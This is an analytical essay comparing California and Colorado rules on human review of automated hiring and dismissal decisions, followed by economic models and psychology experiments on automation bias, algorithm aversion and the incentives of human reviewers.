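
The employer itself decides whether its reviewers meet the standard. If it concludes that they do, it doesn't tell applicants about the technology, so they have little reason to question that conclusion. A California employer that wrongly believed its tool only supported decisions, as many of the employers the ICO interviewed did, would also not send the notices that might have exposed the mistake.

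California's privacy regulations and SB 947 overlap but do not cover the same employers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the privacy regulations apply only to businesses covered by the underlying privacy act, whereas SB 947 also binds cities, school districts and the state itself. An employer that gives the notices required by SB 947 need not give substantially similar ones under other state laws, but this does not exempt it from the privacy regulations. From July 2027, a large company that dismisses people based on a score may have to comply with both.

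### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements that were dropped, including annual impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement, SB 26-189, focuses on individual decisions and what the people affected can find out and challenge. The definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* extend its protection to employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity there.

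Colorado's law applies when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about employment. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) breaks the definition into two conditions. The output must be a more than trivial factor in the decision ("non-de minimis" in the statute), and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people or by constraining the choice. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

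Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that having a human review each output does not by itself exempt an employer from the law. The duties still apply if the score carries some weight in the decision, and the firm says it usually will, because otherwise the employer would have no reason to buy the tool. The law excludes tools that only summarise, organise, translate or route information for a human, as long as they do not produce an evaluation that materially influences the outcome. This exclusion may be hard to apply to AI summaries, because a single sentence judging how well the applicant suits the job, like the one in the summaries that Nghiem and colleagues tested, could bring the whole tool under the law.

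An employer that uses a covered tool must tell people beforehand, which it can do with a prominent notice on its application page. After a rejection, dismissal or other adverse outcome, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in it, let the person correct inaccurate personal data, and offer meaningful human review and reconsideration if the person asks. People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can fix a wrong employment date that lowered her score but cannot have the score changed just because she disagrees with it.

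### Meaningful human review in Colorado

According to Jones Walker's summary, the Colorado statute requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, and not to default to the system's output. The usual requirements of authority, competence and information cover what a reviewer is able to do. The statute also covers how she does the review, so rubber-stamping does not satisfy it even when she was free to disagree.

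It is less clear how anyone would prove that a reviewer defaulted to the output. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that one question at the rulemaking hearing on 26 October 2026 was whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the outcome changes. Counting changed outcomes would be easier, but it would penalise a reviewer who carefully upholds correct rejections.

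The employer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which an employer might use to refuse reviews when it has rejected thousands of people. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules the Attorney General adopted in November specify when a company may decline a request.

The time needed for human reviews depends mainly on how many people request one. In the running example, the software scores 460 applicants and the employer hires one, which leaves 459 possible requests. If one in twenty asked, a reviewer would have 23 files to read, which would take about one working day at 20 minutes each. Reviewing all 459 would take nearly four weeks of full-time work. Unless far more than one in twenty asked, the employer would have trouble showing that the reviews were commercially unreasonable.

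### When the employer has seen the score

"Materially influence" is hard to apply when a manager both saw a score and interviewed the candidate, because it is difficult to tell whether the score affected the choice. In the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Attorney General, who had to write rules before the law took effect, asked for comments on the definition. The August draft contained two alternative standards. Both presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the employer rebut the presumption, but Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, found that they differed in how much the employer would have to show.

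Colorado's revised draft rules of 6 October presumed that a system's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The version adopted on 19 November is stricter because the decision no longer has to match. Staney quotes Rule 6.2, under which a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person counts as influential if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". If the decision went against the output, the employer can use this as evidence to rebut the presumption.

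The employer can also offer rebuttal evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review. Including time fills a gap in the European and Californian tests, which do not mention it. The rule does not set a number of minutes, but an employer whose system logs show forty seconds per file would have to explain how that was enough.

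In a hiring example from Colorado's rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The rules presume that the score influenced him because he saw it during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of his review. If he hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption. In either case, the manager's word that he made up his own mind may not be enough. Staney quotes a warning from the law firm Fisher Phillips that saying a human made the final call is not a rebuttal by itself.

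A tool can also influence a manager who never sees its scores. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that under the adopted rules an output may materially influence a decision if the employer uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information considered. Hiding the scores from interviewers would therefore not help an employer whose software had already chosen which candidates to interview.

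These rules create an incentive much like California's, since an employer that rebuts the presumption takes that use of the tool outside the law. But in Colorado the employer needs records to rebut it, and those records could also be useful if they make managers write down their reasons. The process could also become a formality, with an employer filling in the same form for every candidate or encouraging managers to override a few recommendations so that it can point to the overrides later. If those recommendations were right, the overrides would make hiring worse while making the review look more independent.

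### Deadlines after a rejection

A rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If she asks for more information, the employer has 15 days to supply it. If she asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in the review. This seems right, because a reviewer who starts from a second AI summary may repeat the first tool's mistake.

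The timetable suits dismissals better than hiring. An applicant who receives the explanation on day 30 and immediately requests a review may wait until day 75 for the result. By then the employer has probably filled the vacancy. The review could still correct her record for future openings or reveal an error that affected other people, but it may not get her the interview she should have had. A dismissed employee has more to gain because the employer can still reinstate her, though she may have gone more than two months without pay.

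### The effective date and the xAI lawsuit

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it is uncertain when enforcement will begin. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in the federal district court in Colorado, and the court granted the parties' joint request for an order on timing. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. The Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

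The order restrains the Attorney General but does not change the statutory date, so employers should still comply from 1 January. After the rules were adopted, the Attorney General still had to issue a legal opinion on them, and the state had to file and publish them. They become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen caution that xAI might not file at all. If it does and wins, the law may never apply in its present form.

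Only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's SB 26-189. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation, 40 times the penalty in SB 947. Employers must keep records for at least three years after a decision, which should help an investigator reconstruct what a manager looked at. Staney notes that employers have 60 days to correct a violation.

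### Objections from business and from consumer advocates

The US Chamber of Commerce argues that the Colorado rules go beyond the statute. Commenting on the October draft, it asked the Attorney General to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The objection has some merit because the legislature required that the output affect the outcome, and a manager can see a score without acting on it. The adopted version instead widened the presumption by dropping the condition that the decision match the output.

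The reply is that a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot find out what the manager read or how long the review took, while the employer can easily record both. Without a presumption to rebut, the employer would do better in a dispute if it kept no records. This seems to me the stronger argument when a tool scores or ranks people, though it is weaker for a small employer that reviewed the candidates properly but wrote nothing down.

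The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objects to Colorado's threshold. CCIA (2026) contrasts the state's "non-de minimis" factor with California's requirement that the technology replace or substantially replace human decision-making, and wants exemptions for tools where a human keeps full authority. A single standard would be easier for companies that hire in both states, but full authority is only the third part of California's test. CCIA's exemption would cover a manager who has full authority but confirms a dismissal within a minute without looking at anything.

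Businesses also want more time. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else staged deadlines, and complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the costs. The Attorney General answered that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that this statement does not bind future enforcement or define those words. This criticism is fair, although the court order may give businesses some of the delay they wanted.

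Consumer advocates pushed in the other direction. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, published joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay that addressed the definition of material influence (EPIC, 2026). In October, it called for stronger rules. At the hearing, advocates warned against changes that would weaken consumers' position, and some participants defended the presumption against the business groups.

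For an applicant, the most serious weakness of Colorado's law is probably that human review is available only after the harm, on request, and where commercially reasonable. A defender of the law could reply that reviewing every rejection would remove most of the reason for using the software, and that people at least learn that software was involved. That reply is stronger for hiring than for dismissal, because an employer dismisses few enough people to review each case beforehand, as California's SB 947 requires when the employer relies primarily on software.

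Applicants also cannot sue under the new law. If the Attorney General does not take up a case, an employer faces no consequences under this statute for ignoring a request for review. One argument for leaving enforcement to him is that private lawsuits over late notices and other minor errors could cost employers a great deal while doing little to improve their reviews. How well this arrangement works will depend on how many cases his office pursues, and the office has not yet been able to bring any.

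### The four cases under the three regimes

The table applies the rules to the four cases, assuming that the employer is large enough for California's privacy regulations to apply and that Colorado's rules take effect as adopted. Courts have not yet interpreted any of the three, so the less certain entries are predictions.

| Case | California: SB 947 | California: privacy regulations | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
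|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software rejects everyone below 60 | Human-review rules do not cover hiring | Apply, with notice, explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal unless an exception fits | Applies, with notice, an explanation, and human review on request where commercially reasonable |
| 2. Recruiter opens the top 20 files of 200 | Human-review rules do not cover hiring | Probably apply to the 180 she never opens, but not to the 20 if she passes the three-part test | Applies, because the ranking narrowed the field; the employer has little to rebut this with for the 180 |
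| 3. Manager reads eight files and interviews with scores on screen | Human-review rules do not cover hiring | Probably do not apply, if he understands the scores and can depart from them | Presumed to apply, but the employer can probably rebut this with records of his review |
| 4. Manager confirms a dismissal flag within a minute | Unlawful if he relies solely on the flag, or relies primarily on it without corroboration | Probably apply, because he analyses no other information | Presumed to apply, and the employer has almost no evidence to rebut it |

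None of the three regimes prohibits the automatic rejections in case 1, which are probably unlawful in the EU. California and Colorado let the employer continue as long as it tells people and offers them some recourse. This is closer to the British approach.

California and Colorado differ most clearly in Case 3. If a manager interviews the finalists carefully, his employer can have no duties under the California regulations but still have to assemble evidence in Colorado. If the evidence is good, both states treat the choice as the manager's own. If he did the work but nobody recorded it, the rejected finalists in Colorado get an explanation and can ask for a review, while those in California may never learn that there was a score.

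In case 4, California's SB 947 is the only one of the three that requires a human check before the dismissal, but the manager could perhaps comply by spending two more minutes on the sales figures behind the flag. In Colorado, the dismissal could go ahead, and the employee would then get an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a reviewer who must not default to the flag. If her sales fell because she was on leave, she could tell that reviewer, whereas the California manager could corroborate the flag without speaking to her.

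## When a human reviewer improves the decision, in theory

There are four main reasons to require a human decision. A reviewer may catch the system's mistakes. She may know something relevant that the system does not, for example that an applicant's last employer was unusually demanding. Someone has to answer for the decision afterwards. And an employee about to lose her job may deserve a hearing from another human first.

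Catching mistakes and adding information are reasons to include a human reviewer only if they make decisions better. If she introduces more errors than she corrects, concern for accuracy favors leaving her out. Accountability and a hearing have some value even when the outcome stays the same. An employee of ten years can reasonably want her manager to listen to her and explain his decision, even if he still dismisses her. A hearing can also improve accuracy, as it would for the employee whose sales fell while she was on leave.

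A human decision guarantees neither accountability nor a hearing. The manager in case 4, who confirms a dismissal flag within a minute, cannot explain a decision he did not examine, and he has not listened to the employee. An employer can also provide some of both without a human deciding every case. It can hear applicants who object to an automated rejection, and whoever set the pass mark of 60 can answer for it. But that person could only defend the pass mark in general, not explain why it was right for an applicant whose file nobody read.

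### The condition for better accuracy

Suppose that every case has a right answer, yes or no, and that a share *a* of the system's recommendations is correct. The reviewer's catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects. Her false-override rate, *w*, is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. Accuracy after review is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

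where *a*(1 − *w*) counts the correct recommendations she leaves alone and (1 − *a*)*h* counts the wrong ones she fixes. Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *aw*, or equivalently if

*h*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

This condition is harder to satisfy when the system is more accurate, because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly overturn. The table gives examples with invented reviewers.

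| System's accuracy (*a*) | Catch rate (*h*) | False-override rate (*w*) | *h*/*w* | Ratio needed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.825 |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 5.7 | 0.8675 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 19 | 0.9225 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 19 | 0.951 |

Out of 2,000 recommendations, the system that is 85% accurate gets 1,700 right and 300 wrong. A reviewer with *h* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.1 fixes 120 mistakes but spoils 170 correct recommendations. If she halves her false overrides, she spoils only 85 and fixes more than she spoils. The same improved reviewer would do harm if the employer bought a system that was 95% accurate.

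*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics of human oversight ask why people should supervise systems that organisations adopt because they expect them to decide better than experts. The condition partly supports this objection. A reviewer who ignores the recommendation and decides every case herself improves on the system only if she is more accurate than it is. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only if she overrides the system selectively, in cases where she has good evidence that it is wrong.

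Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this as a signal detection problem. A reviewer has some ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones and, separately, a threshold for how suspicious she must be before she overrides. On the theory's simplest assumptions, in which suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations, the earlier reviewer with *h* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.1 would do best with a much higher threshold. She would then catch only about 12% of the mistakes but spoil about 1.4% of the correct recommendations. Accuracy would rise to about 85.6%, and she would override 3% of recommendations instead of 14.5%.

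So a low override rate can be a sign of good review, and encouraging this reviewer to disagree more often would make her decisions worse. But even with the ideal threshold, she adds only slightly more than half a percentage point. To add much more, she would need better information about the cases.

The override rate alone is very little help in judging the quality of decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Her accuracy is 100% if she overrides all the wrong recommendations and no others, but 33.3% if she overrides only correct ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, which amounts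 to reporting *w* and *h*.

A low catch rate can also have different causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which depends on what the overseer can notice, from intervention, which depends on having the opportunity and resources to act. If a manager notices 60% of the wrong recommendations but feels able to challenge only two-thirds of those, his catch rate is 40%. Training might help him notice more wrong recommendations, but it would not help with the ones he notices and doesn't challenge.

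### Unequal errors and unseen outcomes

The condition counts every error equally, which is often wrong. Suppose that 85% of a tool's dismissal flags are right, and that wrongly dismissing someone is five times as bad as wrongly keeping someone. The ratio needed then falls from 5.7 to about 1.1. The reviewer who fixed 120 mistakes and spoiled 170 correct recommendations does far more good than harm, even though she still lowers accuracy. This is a good argument for reviewing dismissals more willingly than rejections, but it depends on how much worse a wrongful dismissal is, and the employer and the employee may disagree about that.

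Average accuracy can also hide large differences between cases. A system that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time about people returning from a career break. The ratio needed for them is 1.5, so even a mediocre reviewer could help. If the employer knows where the system is weak, it can send only those cases to a human.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe most of the right answers in hiring. An employer learns something about the people it hires but rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. If a recruiter overturns a "reject" and the applicant gets the job, the employer can see how it turned out, but it usually can't when she overturns an "advance". It may therefore know some of the system's errors and some of the reviewer's without being able to calculate *a*, *h* or *w*. Even for the people it hires, "correct" may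 mean only that a manager later gave them a good rating.

Hiring decisions also depend on one another. If there are only eight interview places, a recruiter who adds the applicant ranked 140th has to drop someone else, and the swap helps only if the added applicant is better than the one dropped. The formula is still useful because it shows that an employer needs evidence about both kinds of override before claiming that its reviewers improve accuracy.

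### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The theory is about bosses and subordinates, not hiring software, but it helps explain why someone with the right to reject a recommendation so often approves it.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate look into a set of possible projects. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Learning takes effort for both. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal. She knows he may favour a project for his own reasons, but his proposal still benefits her on average, and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

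Suppose *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9. The boss has the formal right to reverse the subordinate every time, but she makes a real choice in 10% of cases. The subordinate in effect decides 81%, and nothing happens in the other 9%.

A manager who receives a recommendation from software is in a similar position. The software's recommendations can diverge from what the employer wants even though it has no career to advance, for instance if it learned to find people who resemble past hires. The manager in case 4 has formal authority over the dismissal but almost no information. If the flags are right 85% of the time and he knows nothing else, approving them all is his most accurate option. Telling him to be more sceptical would mostly lead him to reject more correct flags.

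Giving a manager the authority to disagree therefore achieves little unless he also has the information to use it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to the subordinate, because they leave the boss less able to investigate. Overload and urgency are both common in recruitment.

An employer might reply that it does not mind the software having real authority if the recommendations are good. That position is coherent, and the time saved may be worth a lot, but an employer that takes it should not also claim that its managers make the decisions.

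### How a better adviser reduces effort

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and epistemic access roughly match the authority and information that most legal tests require. Self-control and fitting intentions concern whether she does the work, and economists have modelled how that changes as the system improves.

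Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model. Their AI finds the employer's best option with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The human finds her own preferred option with probability *e*, but has to work for it. She gains *b* if her preferred option wins and β*b* if the AI's does, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the AI's choice suits her. She works until the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal benefit:

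- (1 − *E*β)*b* if she makes the final decision;
- (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI makes it.

Both expressions fall as *E* rises, so the human puts in less effort when the AI is better. But effort is generally higher when the human decides. If effort *e* reduces her payoff by *e*²/2, *b* is 1, *E* is 0.8 and β is 0.5, she finds her preferred option 60% of the time when she has the final say and only 20% when the AI does. The best theoretical argument for the recommend-only rule is probably that the right to decide gives people a reason to look into the case.

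In this model, however, authority motivates the human only because she wants something different from what the AI would choose. If β is 1, meaning that the AI's choice suits her perfectly, her effort is the same whoever decides. That difference in preferences may be harmless, but one of the paper's examples is a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender. The same manager may also notice things about an applicant that are not in the CV, so an employer who lets her decide could gain information but also get discriminatory decisions.

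A moderately good tool can even leave the employer worse off than no tool. Suppose that the human and the employer want the same thing, and that the human finds effort as burdensome as before. Without the AI, she always finds the best option. With an AI that finds it half the time, she halves her effort, and the chance that at least one of them finds it falls to 75%. This is an extreme case, because few unaided recruiters always find the best candidate, and Athey and colleagues show that under other conditions a better AI always benefits the employer. They also find that an employer may do best to choose a less reliable AI to keep people making an effort, though this would be hard to defend to the applicants who received the extra bad recommendations.

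Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that motivating reviewers by paying them for accuracy becomes ever more expensive as the AI improves. In their model, the AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of the errors. The model is favourable to reviewers because it assumes they never override a correct output. Effort raises a reviewer's pay only when the AI has made a mistake, and mistakes become rarer as *p* falls.

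For example, suppose effort *e* catches a share *e* of the errors and costs the reviewer *e*²/2, and the employer pays her a reward *R* for each correct final decision. She will choose *e* = *Rp*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. To get her to catch 40% of the errors, the employer must pay about 2.7 per correct decision when the AI errs 15% of the time, 8 when it errs 5% of the time, and 40 when it errs 1% of the time. Random spot checks do not solve this problem. Yin and colleagues show that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

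Their remedy is to plant some wrong recommendations and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of 8 sustains the same 40% effort in this example, however accurate the AI is. The method was designed for work such as labelling data, where an employer can know the right answer in advance. In hiring, an employer would have to use old or invented files, or make sure no real applicant lost a place because a reviewer missed a planted error.

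*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about productivity. Once the AI is proficient enough, the worker makes no effort, and if the AI is unreliable, the loss of that effort can outweigh what the AI contributes directly. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, suggests that organisations use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. People would then know which cases to check, as in the example of applicants returning from a career break.

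These models assume that people put in effort in return for a reward, which seems too cynical about some managers and about right for others. A manager who will work with the new employee for years has a strong reason to read the file, whatever the tool recommends, while a recruiter with 200 applications to clear before Friday has much less reason to. The theorems show the direction of the incentives, but measuring how far people defer to the tool takes experiments.

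### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can be harmful even when the reviewer does no harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer concerns about an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, without fixing the algorithm or asking whether to use it at all. The public gets a false sense of security, and blame shifts from the agency and vendor to front-line staff.

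Green's argument about governments also applies to employers, particularly where proper human review exempts a decision from the rules, as it does under Article 22 of the GDPR and California's privacy regulations. If the reviewer has authority and reads the files but seldom catches a mistake, a poor tool receives less scrutiny than it would without her. The objection is weaker against the EU's AI Act, which covers the tool whether or not a person reviews its output.

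One reply to Green is that the evidence does not justify giving up on human reviewers. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and try to identify the conditions under which oversight works. This weakens Green's claim about what people can do, but it does not justify a policy that requires a human reviewer without ensuring those conditions are met. Green instead proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then seek public approval. Someone who accepts the reply could still support asking agencies for evidence that their oversight works.

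A stronger reply is that human review legitimises a bad tool only if people would otherwise have fixed it or stopped using it. Without a review requirement, a private employer might drop the reviewer and keep the tool. Private companies also have no obvious equivalent to public approval, although a union could bargain over the tool. Green's objection therefore seems a much better reason to regulate the tool as well as the reviewer than to abolish the reviewer, especially in dismissals, where the employee also has an interest in a hearing.

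### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can be blamed for a failure even when they had limited control over what the system did. She uses the term because the blame they take protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when the reactor was actually losing it. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and managers had ignored problems with the filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish finds the same pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software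 had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down.

A recruiter or manager who clicks "confirm" becomes a moral crumple zone if the employer gives him forty seconds per file and a tool that doesn't show the reasons for its recommendations, then blames him for a discriminatory rejection. Requiring him to sign each decision could make this worse, because his signature would suggest control he did not have.

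The concept fits some reviewers better than others. The manager in case 4 had one file and could have opened it, so he deserves a good part of the blame. Elish also sets legal liability aside and writes about how the public assigns blame. Data protection law and the state rules on automated decisions place their main duties on businesses, so a manager does not take on the employer's liability just by signing. He could still lose his job over the decision. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers who override the software, but not those whose employers blame them for failing to override it.

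Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer and its software. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already spent months on the causes. She expects crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised event. A wrongful dismissal can produce an immediate dispute in which the manager is the obvious person to blame. A wrongful rejection seldom does, because the applicant usually doesn't know that it was wrong, so the more likely failure in hiring is that nobody answers for it.

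## Experiments on following automated advice

A reviewer improves a system's decisions only if she catches enough of its mistakes without overturning too many of its correct recommendations. By the 1990s, long before most employers had AI tools for hiring, psychologists were using flight simulators to measure how well people do this. In a simulator, unlike in a personnel office, the researcher knows the right answer to every case.

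### The simulated flight task

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 undergraduates, not pilots, fly a simulated aircraft. They compared the half who had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions with the half who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the task. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. This happened 100 times over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

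The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of these events, no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could have avoided both kinds of mistake.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
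| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. For the six silent events, any response counted as correct, in both groups.)

The experiment produced both forms of automation bias. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

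The aid still helped overall. Students gave about eleven more correct responses because of it when it was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the net gain would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20% of events.

The students also did slightly better than the aid would have alone, with 88.7% correct against 88%. Their catch rate was about 47% and their false-override rate just under 6%, although many of the false overrides may have been missed button presses rather than disagreements. The catch rate was 8.3 times the false-override rate, and it must be more than 7.3 times as high for people to improve on an aid that is right 88% of the time.

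An employer with similar results would make more accurate decisions overall and could fairly call the tool a success, but the people the tool misjudged would have been better off with a reviewer who had never seen its advice.

### Why people stop checking

The students knew that the aid could fail, and on average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Blind faith in the aid therefore does not explain their errors very well. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but doubting the aid in general was not enough to make them check it in a particular case.

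Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review research on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. They explain much of both by attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the joystick and gauge task, the joystick needed constant attention, while a computer seemed to be looking after the gauges. A recruiter who answers emails and arranges interviews while clearing a queue of scored applications is in much the same position.

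Past accuracy makes this worse. If a system is right 95% of the time, a person who checks everything confirms 19 correct recommendations for each mistake she finds. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, so she learns to skip more. Skipping some checks is sensible, because it leaves time for other work. It's harder to defend when the contradicting evidence is on the same screen, as it was for the students.

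People may also feel that the system shares the responsibility. In *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000), Skitka suggested that people slack off when a computer is part of the team, as they do in groups, and that some treat it as an authority. Her data fit the first idea, since students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. This is only a correlation, and careless students may have come to believe it afterwards because it was convenient. In a second experiment by Skitka, 48 pairs of students missed about as many unannounced events as 48 students working alone. Adding a second reviewer may therefore help less than an employer hopes, though the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do.

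Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. In simulator trials that Aviation Today describes, the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had heard beforehand about five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

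So the pilots knew the right procedure but did not follow it. Pilots learn from experience what to check, but they also learn that the warnings are usually right. A manager who has used a scoring tool for years could similarly come to rely on the score alone, even if she can explain why nobody should.

Experts can still gain far more from a good system than they lose to automation bias. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (BrainFacts) describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for ligament tears in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. Those errors added less than two percentage points to the error rate, while using AI reduced the overall rate by more than nine.

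### Why people sometimes reject the algorithm

In other experiments, people rely on algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three of them, participants played admissions officers and used information such as test scores, work experience and interview quality to predict how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw human predictions, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's, usually their own.

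The model predicted the students' success much better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 between predicted and actual success, against 0.16 for the participants. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen it beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

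The model's predictions were typically off by more than 20 percentile points, so participants had good reason to think it was not very accurate. But they were wrong to expect to do better themselves.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the man's actual weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

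The researchers measured the weight each person put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

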